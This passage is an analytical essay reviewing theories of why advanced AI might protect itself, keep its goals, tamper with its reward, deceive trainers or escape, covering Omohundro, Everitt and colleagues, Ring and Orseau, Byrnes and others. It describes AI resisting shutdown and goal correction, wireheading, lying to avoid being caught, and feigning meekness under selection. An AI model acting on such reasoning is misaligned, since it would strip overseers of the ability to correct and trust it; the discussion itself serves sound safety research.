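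A goat keeps back from a cliff edge because it is afraid of heights, while the chess robot keeps back because it couldn't play chess if it were smashed. An AI without evolved drives could therefore avoid some of the dangers that animals avoid through fear, by reasoning about what its goals require. But it would have to foresee the fall, whereas a young goat can be afraid even if it has never seen anything fall. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise explains self-protection without appealing to a survival instinct, and reviews experiments in which language models resisted shutdown in contrived situations.

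Even in theory, a rational agent would sometimes change its goals, and Omohundro and Bostrom both list such cases. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that cares about others. It may delete part of its goal if storing that part takes more resources than the part is ever likely to be worth. It may also change its goal to gain something from other agents. Agents that can inspect its goals will trust it more if it really wants to keep its promises. A genuine desire for revenge could deter attackers in the same way. People sometimes make changes like these too. A couple who aren't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

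Survival can matter less to a software agent than its goal does. A chess program that could pass its goal to a faster copy might have no reason to avoid being deleted. Bostrom says survival tends to matter more to people because it is usually one of their final goals.

An agent with a modest goal can also keep working after it seems to have met that goal. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them repeatedly in case it made a mistake. Each check is worth less to it than the one before, but it keeps checking as long as nothing else is worth more.

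Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of possibilities that the program searches. The program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, and hiding the plug isn't a move in chess, so the program could never choose it, however much computing power it had. This is right about ordinary chess programs. Having a goal is therefore not enough to make an agent protect itself, and Omohundro's argument also requires a robot with a model of the world that includes the robot itself, its plug and the person reaching for it.

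### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument about protecting goals. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. They found that Omohundro's conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

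Suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches to wanting staples, it will make 5 paperclips and 200 staples. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent that would reason differently about this choice.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Score for keeping | Score for switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that a new goal would change its later actions | 100 | 5 | Keeps its goal |
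| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 200 | Switches |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its later actions would stay the same | 100 | 100 | Either |

The hedonistic agent is like a worker who would rather earn 200 pence than 100 pounds because 200 is the bigger number. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for this agent, no plan beats adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest possible score, which is 1 in their model. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the maximum possible. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function with a command. After using the command, it has no reason to play well. It may still care about staying switched on and stopping anyone from changing the function back, though in other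 versions it wouldn't care whether it survived.

The ignorant agent may damage its own goal by accident because it doesn't realise that changing the goal would matter.

They prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing as well as possible by its original goal, it will keep doing so however it modifies itself. It can rewrite itself to run faster, but it won't change what it wants if that would mean fewer paperclips. It can also learn. A chess player who improves with practice may play quite differently after a year, but in this model she has followed the same rule throughout, because the rule includes how she learns from her games.

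Everitt and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent serves its original goal well, since that is what it sets out to do. The hedonistic agent can foresee exactly what will happen and still abandon its goal, so intelligence is not enough to make goals last. But the realistic agent keeps its goal without feeling any attachment to it. Whether a purely rational mind would have a reason to keep its goals therefore depends on which of these agents it resembles.

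The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. Nobody can foresee that for a large neural network, and a realistic agent that misjudged an upgrade could lose its goal. Everitt and colleagues say this assumption is the next one to relax.

They also point out that a lasting goal can be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may stop that learning so that its current goal doesn't change. It may also stop exploring, since unfamiliar actions usually serve its current goal less well.

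### Tampering with the reward signal

Even the realistic chess agent can cheat if its goal is to receive reward. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each win and expects to win 60% of its games, for an average of 0.6 per game. If it finds that it can alter the program that reports the results so that it gets 1 every game, it will do so, because 1 is better than 0.6 by its present goal. Its goal hasn't changed, but its reward no longer depends on whether it wins. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it.

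Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world, which the agent can program to change any observation before it arrives. They compared four idealised agents.

- A reinforcement learner programs the box to show it the highest reward at every step. From then on, all it has reason to do is survive.
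- An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result programs the box to show it that result.
- An agent that aims to predict its observations correctly gives itself something easy to predict, such as a picture that never changes.
- An agent that seeks knowledge about the world leaves the box alone, because observations that it invented would tell it nothing new.

The first three tamper because their scores depend on what reaches them through the box. Omohundro makes a similar point in his talk. A chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins somewhere. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without winning any games, but this wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win games, and that robot can work this out in advance.

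That is a good answer for chess, where the rules define a win precisely. "Make people's lives better" is much harder to define without relying on a signal that an agent could fake, such as a smile or a high rating. The agent also needs a good model of what causes its observations, or it can't tell winning from seeming to win.

The word "wireheading" comes from rats with electrodes in their brains, but the agents in these models don't feel pleasure. They tamper with their reward because doing so gives them the highest score. Leaving pleasure out of an AI would therefore not prevent this tampering.

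### Death as a reward of zero

Omohundro expected almost any advanced AI to protect itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found that some perfectly rational agents would instead seek their own death.

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, and no real computer could run it. Roughly, it considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

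The probabilities an agent gives to everything it might see next normally add up to 1, but AIXI's can add up to less. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will see nothing because it is dead, so a total of 0.9 means an estimated 0.1 chance of death. They prove that an agent maximising its total reward treats death of this kind exactly like a state where the reward is always 0, without anyone having to program that 0 into the agent.

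Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of −1 at each. Without discounting, living is worth −10 to it and dying is worth 0, so it prefers to die. If the designer adds 2 to the reward at every step, each step is worth +1, living is worth +10, and the agent prefers to live.

This is odd because adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change the agent's preferences, just as giving every student two extra marks doesn't change their ranking. It matters here because the hidden 0 for death stays at 0 when the other rewards rise. If the designer had included death as an ordinary state with a reward of 0 at each of the ten steps, adding 2 to every reward would have made death worth 20 and living worth 10, so the agent would still have preferred to die.

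Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and at least one option has positive value, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became clever enough to find out how. They also admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

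So whether a rational agent stays active can depend on something as arbitrary as where its designer set zero on the reward scale. This supports the worry that a mind of pure reason might stop. But adding 2 to every reward fixes the problem without involving emotion. Omohundro's reasoning about means also still holds. His chess robot protects itself because it has games to win, whereas an agent that can expect only losses has a reason to switch itself off.

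The longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, even if it is in danger. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death at each step, which is 10% under one and zero under the other. After it survives 20 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, as much weight as the safe one. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, only AIXI's death could correct its mistake, and it can't learn from that. This effect applies only to risks it has taken, so if it has never jumped off a cliff, it can still believe that the jump would kill it.

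Evolved fears partly solve this problem. A goat cannot learn from a fatal fall, but goats that were careless near cliffs left fewer descendants. An AI without such fears would have to learn about deadly risks another way, perhaps from its designers or from records of what happened to others. Martin and colleagues warn against expecting every agent to behave like AIXI, since the agents engineers can build may differ in ways the theory leaves out.

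### What inconsistent preferences cost

All these models assume that the agent has a utility function. Omohundro expects this of an advanced AI because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, such as not being circular, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro argues that an agent that breaks these conditions can lose resources without gaining anything it values. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives around in circles.

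Philosophers call this a *money pump* when money is involved. Take the diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to cheese, and cheese to soup. Suppose she starts with soup and £10, and will always pay £1 to exchange a dish for one she prefers.

1. The waiter offers her cheese for her soup and £1. She prefers cheese to soup, so she accepts and has £9 left.
2. He offers her salad for her cheese and £1. She accepts and has £8 left.
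3. He offers her soup for her salad and £1. She accepts and has £7 left.

She has the soup she started with and is £3 poorer. After ten exchanges, she has no money left.

Omohundro thinks that competition pushes agents towards consistency, because rivals look for inconsistencies and exploit them. An AI that could improve itself would also remove inconsistencies that nobody had found yet, as long as this didn't take too many resources.

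But the diner loses money only if she meets such a waiter and never notices what he is doing. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent beliefs, which can lead people to accept a set of bets that are certain to lose overall. Someone who never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, has little to fear from inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out. The same is true of most inconsistent preferences. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI would be driven to become an expected utility maximiser, and that real agents can only be approximately rational.

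Another objection is that an agent can be consistent without having a goal, like the mind that gives every outcome a utility of zero. Everitt and colleagues point out that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, because you can define one that is highest when the agent does what it was going to do anyway. For a robot that twitches at random intervals, that function would give the highest utility to twitching at exactly those intervals. The function is useless for prediction, because you can't write it down until you already know what the robot will do.

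So Omohundro's conclusion that an AI would protect itself and gather resources depends on more than consistency. The AI must also care about something it can affect over a long period, such as how much good chess it plays. Many useful machines would have goals like that, but the goals would come from how somebody built or trained them, not from the theorem alone.

### Heylighen's objection

These models assume a separation between intelligence and goals that may be impossible in any real mind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) makes this objection to both of Bostrom's theses.

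Heylighen's argument starts with the number of possible futures. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰ possible sequences (about 4 × 10⁸⁸), which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Life outside chess has no fixed list of moves, so there are far more possible sequences. No agent can examine every sequence that might be relevant, which Heylighen calls the *frame problem*. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world, then worked out every consequence of every action, and only then asked which it preferred would never act.

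Minds that work must therefore ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks that their values determine what they ignore. An animal watches the hawk and ignores the clouds. When it finds the smell of food foul, it is both evaluating the food and predicting that the food will make it ill. He argues that evolution built knowledge and values together in this way, so they can't vary independently. Language models get round the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they pick up human values in the process. An AI that ignored everything except its paperclip count would lose this guidance and face the explosion of possibilities again.

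One reply is that a machine can learn what to ignore. A chess program can play against itself many times and learn to estimate its chance of winning from the position on the board. It can then look a few moves ahead and use that estimate instead of following each line of play to the end of the game. If there are 30 possible moves at each turn, looking at every possibility for four moves means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. If the program also learns to pick out the three most promising moves each time, it has only 3⁴, or 81, to consider. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* cites learning programs that play chess and Go better than any human. Heylighen uses chess to show how hard the problem is, but these programs succeed at it, and nothing suggests that they feel anything about the game.

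The method isn't tied to one goal either. If the program gets a point for losing instead of winning, the same learning procedure will teach it which positions are good for losing. This fits part of what Heylighen says. A skilled agent's knowledge is full of evaluation, and a program that is expert at winning can't become expert at losing just by changing one number, because it has to learn new estimates. But those estimates can serve whatever goal the designer chose, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

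The method doesn't work well for some goals. Suppose the goal is to open a lock with a 20-digit code, and a wrong code gives no sign of how close it was. No code looks more promising than any other, so the agent has no basis for an estimate and can only keep guessing among 10²⁰ possibilities. A very intelligent mind could still have this goal, but its intelligence would hardly help it find the code.

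Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. He accepts that computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems, but says that rules of thumb that work for one kind of problem often fail for another. A company can't let an AI run a million real factories to learn what leads to more paperclips. At present, the practical way to give a machine broad knowledge of the world is to train it on human writing, and it picks up human values in the process. This is his best argument, and it gives some reason to think that AI systems built this way will usually have recognisably human standards. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely.

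Heylighen's discussion of safety also counts against the idea that knowledge and values are inseparable. He says that developers must train language models to refuse requests for help with bombs, blackmail and breaking into computers, and that users sometimes get round this training. If human knowledge couldn't be separated from human decency, a model that knew how to make a bomb wouldn't need this training.

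He rejects instrumental convergence for similar reasons. An agent that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, every way of dealing with each, and how those solutions would interact. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but makes rust a problem. He is right that no agent could finish this list, but an agent can act on one obvious obstacle without listing the others. Omohundro's robot only has to notice that someone is about to unplug it, just as a shopkeeper can lock the door at night without working out everything else that might go wrong.

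Heylighen also argues, citing Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), that nothing in the way people select and train AI would make it want power. Animals compete for rank because their ancestors had to compete for food and mates, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake. But the convergence argument is about wanting power as a means to something else, and an AI selected for usefulness can have a reason to want power whenever it would help finish a task.

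## What evolution gave the brain, and what an AI would have instead

In a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animals' urges to survive and to dominate came from evolution, so a machine that never evolved might have neither. Intelligence can help an animal dominate without making it want to, just as horns help it win fights without making it want to fight. We tend to assume that anything clever will want to be in charge because clever individuals gained rank and mates among our primate ancestors. Zador and LeCun's best example is the Asian elephant. The females live in cooperative groups with no clear ranking, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun think testosterone explains this difference better than intelligence does.

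The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a love of power. But they have no bearing on Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself in order to win games, or on whether a mind without evolved drives would do anything at all.

Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that LeCun remains unworried and blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on flaws in the closed environments where developers run them ("leaky sandboxes"). Such flaws explain how an agent could get out, but not why it would then do any harm. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) describes his company's alternative to language models, "world models" meant to predict what will happen next and choose the best action. But knowing that a cup will smash if you push it off the table isn't enough to decide whether to push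 it. Something has to rank the outcomes, and LeCun's 2022 design paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, includes a fixed module for this, which he compares to pain, pleasure and hunger. A machine built to that design would have drives written by engineers instead of evolved ones.

Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur and neuroscientist, reaches a similar view from anatomy in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, learns a model of the world that works like a map. A map shows how to get to a town but doesn't provide a reason to go there. Motives come from the rest of the brain, which he calls the old brain. For example, a hungry animal might be able to reach food by following a river or by crossing a field where tigers live. Its neocortex models both routes, while its old brain produces the hunger and the fear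 of tigers. A machine with only a neocortex would have the model of the routes but not the hunger or fear.

That machine sounds a lot like Gros's robot waiting in the corner. Hawkins sees the problem and says nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. So designers will have to add goals. He expects them to add safeguards too, like the system in his car that brakes for an obstacle even when he doesn't. He therefore sees little danger.

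### Byrnes's two subsystems

Many neuroscientists dislike talk of an old brain and a new one because it resembles the mistaken "triune brain" theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made popular. In that theory, evolution wrapped a mammal's emotional brain around a lizard's brain, then added the neocortex around both. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers, and crocodiles and birds have a region closely related to the neocortex. The neocortex also needs other regions, such as the thalamus and the hippocampus, to think.

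Steven Byrnes agrees with these criticisms but thinks Hawkins was right that learning and motivation have different sources. His account, which he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch, regardless of when they evolved.

1. More than 90% of the human brain by volume starts life knowing nothing, much like a neural network before training. This is the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions. At first it produces useless output, such as twitches.
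2. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes largely fix what it does. For example, a mouse has an inborn circuit that detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, and this circuit triggers another that makes the mouse run.
3. The Steering Subsystem also sends reward to the Learning Subsystem. To simplify, a squirrel gets reward for burying nuts and a person gets it for gaining status, so similar learning machinery produces very different habits.
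4. Genes can't specify a reward for paying off a loan, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a loan. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict how the Steering Subsystem will react to whatever the animal is thinking about.
5. A thought that predicts reward becomes attractive. In this way a person can badly want to get out of debt, although no innate drive has anything to do with debt.

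Asterisk illustrates the Thought Assessors with laughter. Babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but they are basically safe, as when a parent tickles them. On Byrnes's theory, an inborn circuit produces this laughter, and a Thought Assessor learns which other situations set it off, so years later the same person laughs at a rude joke during a speech.

The theory is plausible, but researchers have yet to test most of its details. Asterisk cites a 2023 study which found that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as you would expect if those regions hold many separate instincts while the cortex repeats one general learning method. Research on songbirds shows that reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely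 each note matches the memory. The same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Neither finding shows that a mammal's mind would still work if you replaced its Steering Subsystem with a different one, which is roughly what an engineer would be attempting.

### Which drives an AI would need

Byrnes sorts the possible drives of a brain-like AI into three classes.

| Class of drive | Examples | Would a brain-like AI have them? |
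|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps an inborn interest in speech and people | Yes, or it would never become intelligent |
| Human but not needed | Hunger, pain, fear of spiders, love, guilt, a sense of fairness | Only if someone worked out how they operate and put them in |
| Newly invented | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | Yes, if programmers write them |

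Curiosity belongs in the first class because a learner that knows nothing can't tell that exploring is useful. Once it knows a good deal, it could do without the drive, because it would have learned that investigating surprises often leads to better solar cells. Curiosity may also need some direction, since a mind with no other drive might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people or machines. Byrnes therefore accepts a limited version of the worry about inert minds. He thinks the list of necessary drives is short, but that an AI with no evolved drives might never get started. Later simulations of curiosity are relevant to that possibility.

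He also thinks Hawkins's reassurance misses the point. A cortex by itself may well be harmless because it has no desires, but people will build one to get something done, so they will attach a source of reward. A programmer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it when a bank balance rises. Byrnes expects this to work well at first. Then the AI would become clever enough to notice that borrowing money or breaking into the bank's computers also raises the balance. Guilt might stop a human accountant from breaking in, but the AI would feel none unless the programmer had built it in.

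This argument doesn't depend on Byrnes being right about the anatomy of the brain, because anyone who uses reinforcement learning has to supply a reward function. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't depend on anatomy either. Hawkins's does, because his argument requires a neocortex that has no motives of its own. Curiosity, for example, might arise from how the cortex is organised, in which case copying the cortex would also copy some motivation. That would also weaken Byrnes's claim that engineers could leave out most human drives without harming the AI's learning.

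### Alien goals, steadily pursued

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be dangerous because it would work so well, not because it would be unstable.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be ruthless by default. Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it successfully for years. Its actions can't be random, so it must have some way of finding ones that work. It could have learned them by imitating people, which is how he thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities, or it could have desires about the future and search for whatever actions would fulfil them. He expects superintelligence to need that kind of search, which he argues is ruthless unless someone makes it otherwise. For example, punishing such an AI whenever it is caught lying gives it a reason to avoid being caught, and rewarding it when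 people are happy gives it a reason to drug them.

An AI could be ruthless in this way only if its goals lasted, and Byrnes expects them to last longer than ours. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes 2025), he attributes much of human character to an innate drive called Approval Reward. It makes you feel good when a friend seems pleased with you and bad when she seems annoyed, and the effect spreads to times when you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes argues that most of our desires about our own desires come from this drive. You want to have roughly the desires that would impress the people you admire. If they would admire you for growing out of your old ambitions, you will be happy to grow out of them.

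An AI without Approval Reward would have no such reason to welcome a change to its goals. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that goal until it succeeded, like the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues. A brain-like AI could still lose its goal, however, by misjudging a change to itself.

Byrnes also expects fewer inner battles. Someone on a diet wants the cake and wishes he didn't, and on this account the wish comes largely from Approval Reward. An AI without that drive could still have two goals that compete for its time, but it needn't try to rid itself of either. Suppose it divides ten hours between solar cells and batteries, and its utility is the logarithm of the hours spent on one plus the logarithm of the hours spent on the other:

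U = ln x + ln y

Spending five hours on each goal gives a utility of ln 25, or about 3.2, while spending nine hours on one and one on the other gives ln 9, or about 2.2. As the hours for either goal approach zero, the utility falls without limit. So by its present standards, the worst thing this agent could do is delete one of its goals and spend no time on it.

Byrnes notes, however, that an agent whose reward is intact may come to want the reward itself. Like the tampering agents in the formal models, it would then alter its reward function to always give the maximum, and he expects it to protect its desire for reward as it did so. So on his account, leaving out the evolved drives would, if anything, make a mind's goals harder to change, and would not make it idle or fickle.

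### What psychopathy can show

Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require social drives, mainly because some people seem to manage without them. He says he has known several high-functioning sociopaths well. They understood language, science and other people, and they carried out elaborate plans, but they didn't care whom they hurt. One of them, he says, used to be his boss and now heads research at a major American university. We would certainly call an AI intelligent if it could do everything such a person can do.

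A few acquaintances are weak evidence, and the clinical picture of psychopathy is less flattering. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who were charming and often clever but followed no life plan and threw away jobs and marriages for almost nothing. Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the standard clinical measure, rates people on 20 traits. These include traits Byrnes has in mind, such as callousness and lack of remorse, but also impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, which come close to describing a mind whose goals don't last.

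Still, the checklist doesn't require all of these traits at once. The maximum score is 40, and researchers in North America commonly use 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. Someone who scored 0 for impulsiveness, irresponsibility and lack of long-term goals, and 2 for everything else, would score 34. Callous and impulsive traits are only moderately correlated, so a person can have many of one kind and few of the other. The samples are probably biased too. Hare developed the checklist largely with prisoners, and a psychopath who plans carefully is less likely to end up in prison. Byrnes's acquaintances have the opposite bias, since a psychopath who couldn't plan at all would be unlikely to become his boss.

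One callous person who plans well shows that a mind can be intelligent without normal social drives. Showing that a mind *built* without them would pursue its goals steadily takes more evidence, and Byrnes's own theory gives some reason to doubt that it would. He argues that people rarely stick to long plans for the sake of the distant result. A student who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in fifteen years feels pride today in being the kind of person who is going to be a doctor. Someone saving up for a car enjoys telling his friends about it. In both cases, Approval Reward motivates the effort along the way.

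If that is right, people with weak Approval Reward should find long plans difficult. When a reader asked whether sociopaths are like this because their Approval Reward is weak, Byrnes answered "Basically yes", adding that their sympathy is weak too. Cleckley's patients fit what his theory predicts. A brain-like AI with no Approval Reward might turn out like them, dropping the solar cell as soon as something else offered a quicker reward.

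Byrnes could reply that, in his model, value can pass backwards along a plan. If a Mars colony is rewarding and needs an oxygen machine, the thought of the machine becomes rewarding too, and then so does the thought of the lubricant for its gears. An AI could be rewarded at every step this way without caring what anybody thought of it. It would also have fewer distractions than psychopaths, who still get bored and want sex, money and excitement, whereas an AI might want only solar cells. This seems a reasonable answer, but it relies on how the AI would be designed, and psychopathy provides no evidence for it. We can also learn very little about philosophical Vulcans from psychopaths, because psychopaths have plenty of feelings of their own.

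### Objections to the ruthless default

The most obvious objection readers raised in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* was that people pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and says social instincts are the reason. He thinks there is probably a way to build something similar into an AI, and his prediction of ruthless AI assumes that nobody finds it.

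Some readers doubted that imitation and ruthless search are the only ways to become capable. People learn all the time from surprises, which seems to involve neither. Byrnes answered that if another route to superintelligence looked promising, many researchers would already be working on it and he would have heard. That is a fair reason to doubt that a third route exists, but a weak reason to say that there are only two.

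Another commenter thought developers could give an AI a decent character and then keep training that character as the AI learned. People do something like this when they interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. In response, Byrnes imagined a group of AIs sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, where they invent whole new sciences. To get that far without human help, they would need some standard for telling good ideas from bad ones. He expects learning from that standard to swamp the character they started with. The commenter replied that the character need not fade if part of what the AIs learn from always concerns how they behave. Byrnes hasn't shown that this approach must fail, but nobody has shown that it would work over thousands of simulated years.

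Another argument is that real affection may have been easier to evolve than a perfect imitation, because someone who only pretends to care about his friends has to keep up two stories, and people are good at spotting this. Developers could put similar pressure on an AI, and unlike a person's friends, they can inspect its workings and run it again under different conditions. Byrnes doubts that keeping two stories straight is hard, since people do it whenever they discuss a television character and the actor together. He adds that an AI trained to get rid of suspicious thoughts may learn to conceal them. The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because evolution selected the human reward function over many generations, whereas programmers usually write an AI's reward function directly, so there may be no comparable process to make it kinder.

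One objection concerns whether such an AI would be stable. An AI that plans can only choose what looks best according to its own model, and no model is perfect. If you search a badly printed map for the shortest way home, you are quite likely to pick a road that exists only because of a misprint, since a false short cut can look shorter than any real road. Comparing more routes makes this more likely. An AI with a faulty model and a powerful search would keep choosing plans that looked wonderful and failed. To be capable, it would have to learn to distrust plans that look too good, and the commenter suggests that this caution might also make seizing power less attractive. That suggestion is speculative, because a well-tested plan to seize power could still look good. But the objection does identify a real gap in the case for steady ruthlessness, because a powerful search produces competent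 behaviour only when the model is good enough.

### Putting the social drives back

If human decency comes from a few innate drives, engineers could try to copy those and leave out the rest. Byrnes (2026) explores this idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would keep Approval Reward and a related drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes you feel good when a friend feels good. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He still takes a "ruthless sociopath AI" as his starting point, though he mentions finding a subtle mistake in his earlier thinking about ruthlessness.

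Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. But he sees three ways the plan could fail.

The AI might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears. People reliably sympathize with their families and not with bacteria, but they disagree about flies.

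The AI's honesty might also depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he often pictures someone finding out, but a superintelligence might be certain that nobody would. But some people try to live up to a figure such as Jesus or a cartoon hero. They can't win a cartoon hero's approval by deceiving him, so their pride in living up to him may not depend on the chance of discovery.

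Finally, the AI's desires about results might gradually crowd out its desires about how to behave. This threat to lasting goals comes from adding a human drive rather than leaving one out. A mind with only the heroin-drip goal would be horrifying, but it wouldn't face this threat, because it would have no pride in its own honesty to begin with.

Waser sees human-like emotions as a source of stability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that the space of possible minds is so large that we can't safely assume anything about what an alien one would want. Waser replies that the space of *stable* minds is probably much smaller. He thinks in terms of attractors, the states a changing system tends to settle into. If there are only a few, a design's safety depends on whether a dangerous one is nearby. He recommends building minds like ours because we know that region of the space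 best.

Waser doesn't demonstrate that the space is small, and cites only one work on evolution to support it. The models in Everitt and colleagues' paper count against his claim, at least for an ideal agent, since their realistic agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, however strange. Real machines make mistakes when they change themselves, and perhaps some goals survive such mistakes better than others. That would give Waser's claim some support, but someone would still have to show which goals those are, and it isn't obvious that human goals would be among them.

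Waser's case for giving an AI emotions it can't edit is more practical. One rule in Lenat's program Eurisko was that all rules invented by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Another rule got itself credited with other rules' discoveries, and it was hard to stop because the rules could rewrite any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't alter it. Waser thinks guilt and shame protect people in the same way.

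Locked code needn't involve emotion, though, and Lenat's didn't. Human guilt is also less secure than Waser suggests. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post reported that he had deliberately changed the imagined person whose approval he cared about. He said he had been pathologically selfless before this, but afterwards he began to feel proud of doing things for his own benefit, and the deaths of people he loved hardly affected him. This is only one person's account of himself, but if it is accurate, he bypassed his conscience without changing the mechanism that produces it, and an AI might do the same. Locking a drive in place also has a drawback, because the designers would want to be able to change it if they got it wrong.

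### Whether selection could give AI its own drives

Zador and LeCun's argument starts from the fact that AI didn't evolve. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it soon will, or that it already does. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, under which natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. These conditions don't require DNA. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep some and drop others, and new versions keep features of the old ones. Since natural selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves, Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI.

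Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but reject his conclusion. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people have chosen which dogs would breed for thousands of years, and have often got rid of those that bit. Dogs are now much meeker than wolves. Selection favours selfishness when nobody directs it, and so far people decide which AI systems get built.

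In natural evolution, genes pass mainly from parent to offspring, while AI engineers copy good ideas from any company that has them. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes. These differences make selfishness less likely to build up gradually in AI, as it might in a wild population.

Boudry and Friederich's argument supports the claim that an AI's traits will tend to follow what its breeders want. They don't claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

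An AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be meek. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right that selection alone doesn't explain the selfishness, but instrumental convergence, which they set aside, might. Selection could then make the problem worse, since developers would remove the systems that openly resisted replacement and keep those that hid their resistance.

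The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human permission, as computer viruses do. This could happen much as domestic animals sometimes escape and breed by themselves. Blind selection wouldn't necessarily take over, because an escaped AI might be clever enough to plan its own development. If selection did take over, programs that resisted deletion or grabbed more computing time would leave more copies, and after enough generations they would have a survival instinct for the same reason that animals do.

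## What happens when a brain is copied imperfectly

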